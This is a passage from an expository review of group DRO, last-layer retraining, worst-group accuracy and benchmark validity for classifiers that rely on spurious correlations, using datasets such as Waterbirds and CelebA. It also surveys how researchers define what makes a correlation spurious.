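Under standard settings, group DRO was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in these settings, but that is true only of CelebA and MultiNLI.

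### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group lost 15.4 points of accuracy between training and test, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. A low training loss on 56 images is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

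The developer tunes the constant $C$. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. If their training losses were 0.10 and 0.30, the adjusted losses would be 0.37 and 0.33, and the algorithm would raise the weight of waterbirds on land even though their training loss is lower. The term does not depend on the network's parameters, so it affects training only by changing which group counts as the worst. In ERM, it would add a constant to the average loss and have no effect on training.

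The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds it also lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%, and with $C = 4$ the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

### Fixed weights

A simpler way to help small groups is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share, $1/\alpha_g$, or to sample every group equally often. All groups then count equally throughout training, whatever their losses. This minimises the loss on the mixture with equal shares, which can be low even when one group's loss is high. For instance, a network with group losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 has an equal-share average of 0.575. That is lower than the average for a network with a loss of 0.6 on every group, although the first network's worst group has a much higher loss.

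In the search by Sagawa and colleagues, equal sampling reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, and they suspect it overemphasised the rarest group.

Other fixed weights might do better, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some set of weights makes ordinary weighted training reach the group DRO solution. They also give a counterexample for non-convex losses, roughly as follows. One network has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 on both. Group DRO picks the third. Whatever the weights, at least one of the first two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so weighted training never picks the third.

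Fixed weights can also stop working as training continues. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, found that worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments, both when small groups were sampled more often and when their losses were given more weight. On MultiNLI, it dropped sharply only when the losses were reweighted.

Developers can instead discard examples until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet Idrissi and colleagues found that it worked surprisingly well, with a worst-group accuracy of about 89%.

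### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier network usually has two parts. Most of its layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer scores each class with a learned weighted sum of these features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked which part was responsible for shortcuts.

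Networks trained with ERM on versions of Waterbirds were tested on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey. When 95% of the training birds were on their usual background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on grey. When all of them were, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey images reached 95.5% on grey. The ERM networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as they would have without the misleading background, but the background overrode this information in their final predictions.

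These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably helped them recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images whose top half showed a 0 or a 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on their worst group. Refitting the last layer still recovered the harder feature when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. This qualifies Shah and colleagues' earlier finding that networks ignore complex features. A network can learn these features even when its answers don't use them, unless the spurious cue is perfectly predictive and much simpler.

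Their method, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses this result:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without any group labels.
2. Throw away the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Take a small set of images in which every group is equally large, and compute their features.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

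"Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" retrains a model's last layer on group-balanced examples from the validation set and averages the results of ten random selections. On Waterbirds, each selection has 532 images, 133 from each group. The method needs attribute annotations only for the validation set, whereas group DRO also needs them for the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds (91.4% for group DRO), 88.3% on CelebA (88.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (77.7%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (69.9%).

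In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the last layer of networks trained in different ways. Before refitting, ERM scored 68.8% on the worst Waterbirds group and group DRO with early stopping scored 90.6%. After refitting, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six datasets, no method designed for group robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from weighting the features better in the last layer, not from learning better features.

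The network and its pretraining mattered more. A newer network trained with ERM and then refitted reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues also found that strong regularisation, which group DRO had needed in 2019, did little to improve the features on most benchmarks.

Later work has narrowed the claim that refitting is "sufficient". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that refitting helps even when the images used for it are as skewed as the training set. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both training and refitting. Refitting clearly improved on ERM only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, so the benefit comes mainly from balance. Equal groups were not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI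 fell as the ratio approached 1.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but still leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. On Delzer and Bender's small, heavily skewed datasets, methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than either group DRO or last-layer retraining.

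### What the objective promises

Group DRO's guarantee follows from the inequality above. If a network's expected loss is at most $L$ on every named group, then it is at most $L$ on any mixture of those groups. The guarantee covers only such mixtures, and it assumes that examples within each group come from the same distribution at test time as in training. It applies to each group's true loss, which the training loss may underestimate.

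The assumption that only the groups' shares change can fail, as it did for the satellite images that Koh and colleagues studied. Their network did much worse on later images from Africa. A change in each region's share of the data could not explain this drop, because the African images themselves had changed.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge the uncertainty set to allow some change inside each group:

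$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g Q_g \;:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g \Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

The set is hierarchical because both the shares $q_g$ and the groups themselves can vary. Roughly, the condition on $W_\infty$, a measure of distance between distributions, lets $Q_g$ be any distribution obtained by moving each example of $P_g$ by at most $\varepsilon_g$. Jo and colleagues measure this movement in the features that feed the last layer, without letting it change the class label. Small groups get a larger radius $\varepsilon_g$. On Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is almost eight times that for landbirds on land. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the method becomes ordinary group DRO.

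Training adds one step to the algorithm before the weight update. It shifts each example's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have moved further than $\varepsilon_g$. This minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues made the smallest groups differ between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8%, and the hierarchical version's fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. Group DRO scored 91.7% and the hierarchical version scored 93.7%.

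Both Waterbirds scores were unexpectedly higher than on the original data, where the methods got 90.6% and 90.8%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the mislabelled landbirds in the standard dataset. After they corrected the labels, the methods got 94.1% and 95.1% on the original version, so the shift did make the task harder.

A group can also be missing from the objective. Its loss then has no direct effect on training, so the network can improve on the named groups by getting worse on the missing one. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any division into two or more groups contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either the ERM solution is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does. The theorem does not imply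 that every omission does harm, and in a CelebA test with 64 imperfectly chosen groups, group DRO kept most of its advantage.

### The same method with different scores

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still compare new methods with group DRO and last-layer retraining. In November 2025, Park and colleagues reported results for SCER, a method that adds a term to the worst-group loss. SCER averages the features of each group. Differences between these averages across attribute values within a class give a "spurious" direction, and differences across classes with the same attribute value give a "core" direction. The extra term penalises last-layer weights that align with the spurious direction and rewards those that align with the core direction. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds, as different papers report it.

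| Reported by | ERM | Group DRO | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 63.7% | 91.4% | equal sampling: 88.0% |
| Izmailov and colleagues (2022) | 68.8% | 90.6% | ERM with last layer refitted: 91.1% |
| Jo and colleagues (2025) | 62.6% | 90.6% | hierarchical set: 90.8% |
| Park and colleagues (2025) | 69.1% | 78.6% | SCER: 91.2% |

Reported scores for group DRO range from 78.6% to 91.4%. Park and colleagues took the lowest figure from an earlier benchmark by other researchers with their own training settings. SCER therefore leads group DRO by 12.6 points in Park and colleagues' table, but that lead would disappear against the 2019 result. The hierarchical set's lead of 0.2 points on the original data is too small to mean much. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes another new method, lists 89.9% for group DRO and 92.9% for last-layer retraining. The retraining figure and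 its margin of error are identical to those Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2022, so it was probably copied rather than measured again.

Park and colleagues' tests on coloured digits are more informative, because they compare the same methods as the data change. When colour matched the label in 80% of the training examples, group DRO scored 73.1% on its worst group, close to the 75% ceiling set by the randomly flipped labels. It still scored 70.7% when colour matched the label in 95% of examples, but only 38.7% at 99%. SCER fell less, from 73.6% at 80% to 56.0% at 99%. Group DRO can give a rare group more weight, but the group still has the same few examples.

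## What worst-group accuracy measures

Nearly all the scores that researchers report for group DRO and its rivals are worst-group accuracies. To compute one, they take a test set with $n_g$ examples from each group $g$, measure the classifier's accuracy on every group separately, and keep the lowest figure:

$$\mathrm{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \; \mathrm{acc}_g$$

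The bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The measure is still standard. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the main metric on Waterbirds and CelebA, and describes it as the lowest accuracy across "pre-defined subgroups". A failure in a group that nobody defined in advance doesn't appear in this number.

### Five figures for one network

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 65% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so the network's overall accuracy is about 87%, but its worst-group accuracy is 65%.

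| Measure | How the groups count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all test images | by their size in the test set | 87.4% |
| Reweighted average | by their share of the training set | 97.0% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | equally | 84.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | only the lowest | 65.0% |
| Gap between groups | highest minus lowest | 34 points |

Sagawa and colleagues report the reweighted average for Waterbirds because their test set has an even split of backgrounds and their training set doesn't. A plain average over the test images would not estimate accuracy on data like the training data. They multiply each group's test accuracy by the group's training share $\alpha_g$ and add up the results. Waterbirds on land get a weight of 1.2%, so the network's 65% accuracy on them barely lowers the total.

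*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines average accuracy as the accuracy over all samples, so its averages on Waterbirds are not comparable with the 2019 ones. The choice of average can determine whether robustness seems to reduce accuracy. Group DRO's reweighted average in 2019 was 93.5%, below the 97.0% of the network in the table. But Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, so its plain average must have been at least that high, above the network's plain average of 87.4%.

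The accuracy gap between groups is a poor target on its own. A classifier with 60% accuracy in every group has no gap, yet it is less accurate than the network above on all four groups.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of a given class that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and treat the ill and the healthy as the two groups. One classifier correctly flags 60 ill patients and wrongly flags 18 healthy ones. Another correctly flags 85 and wrongly flags 135. The second has the better worst-group accuracy, 85% against 60%, but only 39% of the patients it flags are ill, compared with 77% for the first. Among the models Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

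### Small groups and many groups

A group's score is an estimate from a sample. If a classifier would be right on a proportion $p$ of all possible examples from a group, its score on $n_g$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}$$

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p = 0.8$, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 5.3 points with 56 examples, the size of the smallest Waterbirds training group. Scores from 69% to 91% would fall within about two standard errors of the true accuracy. The standard error is about 3.5 points for the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set and 1.6 points for the 642 in the test set.

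Error bars in papers often show only how much accuracy varies between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained each method's best configuration three times with different random seeds, and report 69.1% ± 4.7 for ERM on Waterbirds. All three networks classified the same test images, so the 4.7 doesn't include uncertainty from which birds were photographed.

Taking the minimum adds a bias. When several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest observed score tends to belong to a group that was unlucky in its sample, so on average

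$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_g\Big] \;\le\; \min_g \, \mathrm{acc}_g$$

where the hat marks the estimate from the sample. Suppose every group has 56 test examples and a true accuracy of exactly 80%. The expected worst-group accuracy is about 74% with 4 groups, 70% with 16 and 66% with 100. Dividing the same test set more finely can therefore lower the score of an unchanged classifier.

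*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the performance gap between groups overstate it, even when the groups' true performance is identical. The bias is largest for small groups, and many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person. Dropping such groups removes the noise but also excludes people who may already be marginalised. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, adds further variation, and the resulting confidence intervals contain the true value far less often than they should.

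### Low scores without a shortcut

A group can also have a truly low accuracy for reasons other than a misleading cue. Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and trained more than 10,000 models on it. Their framework divides a prediction into three factors, which are easiest to read as odds. For an image with shape $x_{\text{core}}$ and background $a$, the odds of waterbird (W) against landbird (L) are

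$$\frac{P(W \mid x)}{P(L \mid x)} = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid W)}{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid L)} \times \frac{P(a \mid W, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid L, x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(L)}$$

The odds that a bird is a waterbird rather than a landbird are the product of three factors, for its shape, its background and how common each class is. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water, so a water background multiplies the odds by 19. The class factor is 0.30, because landbirds are more common. Suppose a landbird on water has a shape five times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. The odds are $0.2 \times 19 \times 0.30$, or about 1.1, so the best guess from the training data is "waterbird".

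Yang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation: the attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test. They distinguish three other kinds of shift that can lower a group's accuracy:

- Class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than another, so the model leans towards the common one.
- Attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare whatever the label. The model has seen few such examples and is less confident about them.
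- Attribute generalisation, where an attribute value appears in the test but never in training.

Worst-group accuracy can be low even when the label and the attribute are almost unrelated. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the label is whether the X-ray has any abnormal finding, and the attribute combines race and gender. *Change is Hard* measures the link between label and attribute by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and below 0.001 for CheXpert. Yet empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored only 41.7% on CheXpert's worst group.

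Worst-group accuracy was only 41.7%, probably because about 90% of the images have the same label. Sampling the two classes equally often, without any record of race or gender, raised it to 74.3%. A developer who responded to the low accuracy by looking for a demographic shortcut would probably have missed the class imbalance.

A group may also be inherently harder to classify. Its images may be blurred, its animals partly hidden, or its labels wrong, as with the landbirds labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. Giving such a group more weight in training helps only to a limited extent.

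The methods in SubpopBench brought consistent gains under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but little under attribute imbalance and none under attribute generalisation. Yang and colleagues also kept a network's features fixed and trained only its classifier on balanced data, much like last-layer retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose over ERM by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance. It changed by 0.0 points under attribute imbalance and fell by 0.4 under attribute generalisation. Each dataset counted only towards its dominant type of shift, so each average covers only a few datasets.

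### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the published SubpopBench results across datasets and found that method rankings often don't carry over from one dataset to another, which matters to developers who use a published ranking to pick a method for other data. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

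NICO++ has photographs of 60 object classes in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Its label and attribute are only weakly related (normalised mutual information of 0.04), and Yang and colleagues removed the rarest label-attribute combinations from the training set, so some test groups have no training examples. It mainly tests attribute generalisation, and there is no strong reason to expect the ranking of methods on Waterbirds to hold on it.

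Noise may explain part of the reversal too. The NICO++ test set has about 350 groups of at most 50 images, so its worst-group accuracy is the lowest of hundreds of accuracies, each measured on a small sample. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods, the best scored 37.78%, equal sampling 35.56% and group DRO 33.33%. If the worst group had 15 images, each gap between these scores would equal one more correct answer in one of three runs. The ranking also depends on what information the methods receive. In the SubpopBench results without any attribute annotations, last-layer retraining had the highest score on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%).

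Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass:

1. ERM failure: a network trained with ERM should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
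3. Convergent validity: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differ more from dissimilar ones.

The last test needs a measure of similarity, and mutual information won't do. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were replaced by noise, the recorded attribute would still match the label, but no network could use it. Bell and colleagues instead train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with each example's loss weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels of the worst test group:

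$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and labels of that group, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ are the reweighted and ordinary networks. Such a ratio is called a Bayes factor. $K$ is zero when both networks predict the group equally well and positive when reweighting improved the predictions.

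$K$ mostly behaved as intended. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted network with group DRO gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. When Bell and colleagues randomly changed some attribute annotations, $K$ detected the spurious correlation less well.

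To score a benchmark's convergent validity, they plotted the correlation between its results and those of each other benchmark against the difference in $K$ between the two. The score is how steeply the correlation falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better. They also built two controls. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and continent is useless as a cue because a simple classifier could not tell the two apart.

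| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
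| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on swapped backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. SubpopBench has no attribute annotations for it, so its "worst group" is the worst class. MultiNLI and Animals vs Plants fail only convergent validity. Although the network had no usable cue in the control, ERM's accuracy varied across the control's groups with a standard deviation of 6.47 points, about half the figure for Waterbirds.

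These verdicts are less certain than they look in the table. Bell and colleagues set no cut-off for passing, and MetaShift's spread across methods is closer to ImageNetBG's than to any other real benchmark's. Bell and colleagues also warn that $K$ values from image networks and text networks are not comparable, but nearly all the benchmarks available to compare with MultiNLI are image datasets. The near-zero $K$ is better evidence against using MultiNLI here, and it is consistent with the 2019 result that equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI's worst group.

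$K$ is almost the same for CheXpert as for Waterbirds, although race and gender are nearly unrelated to the label in CheXpert. Weighting by group size also evens out the classes, so $K$ probably measures how much reweighting helps for any reason, including class imbalance.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer compute $K$ for a new dataset and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They compared this with picking the method with the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones only. Across eight datasets, using the closest benchmark gave the best result on four, by at most 1.1 points, and tied on one. On MetaShift, it did 7.7 points worse than picking by the average over valid benchmarks. The approach is easy to try but has little evidence to support it so far.

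### Test sets where the cue still works

Some claims of robustness rest on a different test, in which researchers train on data from some sources and test on data from others, such as a new hospital. Models that are more accurate on the training sources are usually more accurate on the new one too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. ERM often does best on the new source as well. Some researchers have concluded that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice.

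Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test sets are at fault. The coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy, illustrate why. If colour matched the label in 80% of test images, down from an average of 85% in training, a network that used only colour would score 80% and still beat one that used only shape. The shape rule does better only when the match falls below 75%, and in the actual test set it was 10%.

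Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition in words, that the non-causal correlation must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise outside the training distribution. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so a method can score highest on them without having to resist a harmful cue. They advise building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlation. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also recommend favouring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not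 averaging results across datasets.

*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* finds that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. The absence of accuracy on the line therefore does not prove that a shift is harmful.

Crossed groups avoid much of this problem because worst-group accuracy then scores the examples where the cue misleads separately. Grouping by source alone does not. If a cue works at every hospital in the test set, a network that depends on it can have high worst-hospital accuracy and still fail at the next hospital. A claim of robustness based on new sources therefore needs separate evidence that the cue misleads there. Results on crossed groups support a claim of robustness only to the spurious attribute used to define them.

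Accuracy over a whole test set can also hide harm from spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. Across models, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 chest X-rays from a source left out of training. On a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays, the correlation was −0.60.

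A search like this could find such a subset by chance, so they chose the examples with one set of models and checked the correlation on other models. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples misclassified most often gave a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. In the other datasets, such subsets made up a smaller share, from half of the CivilComments test examples down to 250 of the 3,929 images in PACS, a dataset of objects shown in different styles. In the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart.

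## What makes an attribute spurious

Computing worst-group accuracy requires choosing a spurious attribute first. Sagawa and colleagues chose the background for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA, and later scores on these datasets depend on those choices. The working definition so far has been an attribute that is correlated with the label in training but that the model is not supposed to rely on. This definition doesn't explain what determines which attributes a model should not rely on. Researchers give several answers, which conflict on some of the field's standard examples.

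### Association without causation

In statistics, a correlation between two quantities is spurious if neither causes the other. It may be a coincidence, or a third quantity may drive both. The usual test for causation is to intervene on one quantity and see whether the other changes. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated. Floodlighting a beach would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious. But it is stable, and a model that predicted tidal range from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

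Bell and Wang contrast this with a correlation between the moon's phase and air pollution that arises by chance in one sample and disappears in a new one. Both correlations are spurious in the statistical sense, but only the second is unreliable.

A model can also fail when it relies on a genuine cause. Steinmann and colleagues point to chains in which A causes B and B causes C. Suppose a drought ruins a harvest and the poor harvest raises the price of grain. A model that predicts the price from rainfall will be wrong in a dry year when farmers irrigate their fields.

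For classifiers, the direction of causation is also often unclear. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, treat the label as a cause of the image. A bird's species determines both its shape and its habitat, and neither causes the label, so the term "non-causal" can't distinguish the core feature (shape) from the cue (habitat). Steinmann and colleagues assume a different graph, in which the bird's characteristics cause both its environment and its label, so the background is linked to the label only through a common cause. Both graphs seem defensible, because the first describes how birds come to be and the second describes how a person sorts photographs of them.

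In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) finds the same ambiguity in text. A reviewer may decide on a verdict before writing the review, so that the label causes the text, or an annotator may read the text and then assign the label.

### The standards researchers use

Few researchers define spuriousness causally. One reason may be that nobody can change a bird's species in an existing set of photographs to see whether the background changes too. Bell and Wang searched the literature for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut" and found 713 papers. They screened a random 200, kept 49, and added 16 that other papers often cited. From these 65 they identified four reasons researchers give for objecting to a correlation, then looked for them in the other 513 papers. The final sample has 287 papers, and a paper can be counted under more than one reason.

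| Standard | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Generalisability | hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Causal definition | reflect a causal relation | 12 | 4% |

The shares are approximate because many papers never define the term, and Bell and Wang often had to infer the standard from how a paper justifies its method.

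Relevance works best as a test for spuriousness when the attribute plainly has nothing to do with the answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a film review that names Spielberg. Replacing his name with another director's leaves a positive review positive. Bell and Wang object that researchers often leave "relevant" undefined. They cite Singla and Feizi, who count flowers in photographs of insects as spurious because a flower is not part of an insect, although a flower can be good evidence of which insect is on it.

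Joshi and colleagues offer a way to make relevance precise. Let $Y(a)$ be the right label an example would have if its attribute took the value $a$, and $Y(\neg a)$ the right label if it took some other value. They define a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(\neg a) \neq y \mid A = a,\, Y = y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(a) = y \mid A \neq a,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

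PN is high if removing the attribute would change the correct label, and PS is high if adding it would produce that label. Both are low for the director's name and for the background in Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as more spurious the further its PS is below 1. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any word. The test also requires knowing the correct label after the change, which is possible only once the task has been defined.

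Generalisability is the most common standard, and it has the advantage that failure can be measured. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did worse in Indiana when its training data tied the disease more closely to the hospital, and one can see that this is bad without a theory of relevance. It is harder to decide which unseen data should count. Any correlation fails in some imaginable data, so a model that had to work everywhere could use none. Sreekumar and Boddeti narrow the demand to "natural" shifts, which are those found in passively collected data. Such data may include stop signs with chipped edges but not green ones, so a network may recognise stop signs by their redness. Bell and Wang reply that "natural" still needs interpreting, because a correlation may survive a move to another city but not to another continent. A developer who knows where the model will be used can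 resolve this by naming the places, but one who releases a model for general use can't, at least not completely.

One advantage of human-likeness as a standard is that people can apply it before anything goes wrong. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network which recognises objects by texture alone has failed to capture the task as humans understand it, even if it scores well on every available test. But people differ in how they perceive things. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research draws on Western, educated participants, and that some findings about visual perception change substantially in other societies. Developers also often want systems that outperform people. If a network found a reliable sign of disease that radiologists had missed, the sign would be spurious by this standard.

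A weaker version holds up reasonably well against both objections. It relies on people only to judge which changes to an input should not change the answer, and it does not require the network to perceive inputs as they do. People who perceive pictures differently can still agree that a cow on a beach is a cow. This helps with objects, but not with a medical sign that nobody yet understands.

The case for using harmfulness as a criterion is clearest when a correlation is real and lasting. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, much of which targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups do correlate with toxicity. A filter that learns this will penalise innocent comments. Dias Oliva and colleagues, whom they cite, found that such systems often rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. The generalisability criterion gives no reason to object to using the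 correlation, which may well hold in new data.

Harm, however, depends on what a model is for and whose view of the world it should reflect. Bell and Wang describe an image generator that returns women when asked for a nurse and men in suits when asked for a CEO. Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so the pictures match the statistics, yet they can reinforce a stereotype. Statistics can't settle whether such pictures are harmful, but they can be used to measure which groups a model's errors affect. For a comment filter, the rate at which it flags harmless comments about each group is often enough to make a decision.

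### Cases where the standards disagree

The table applies the four standards to cues from well-known datasets. The verdicts are judgements, and some would change with the details of the application.

| Cue and label | Relevance | Generalisability | Human-likeness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a hand, for "tench" | spurious | fails outside anglers' photographs | acceptable as support, not alone | little harm |
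| gender, for "blond" | spurious | holds in similar photographs | spurious | depends on the rule |
| negation, for "contradiction" | needed | fails in more natural text | needed | no obvious harm |
| habitat, for "waterbird" | depends on the task | often holds in the wild | acceptable | depends on the use |

The tench is a freshwater fish and one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores, which makes it easy to see which patches mattered. For the tench, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up like a trophy. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports a similar result from altering photographs until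 a network classified them as tench. Human fingers and even faces appeared in the altered images.

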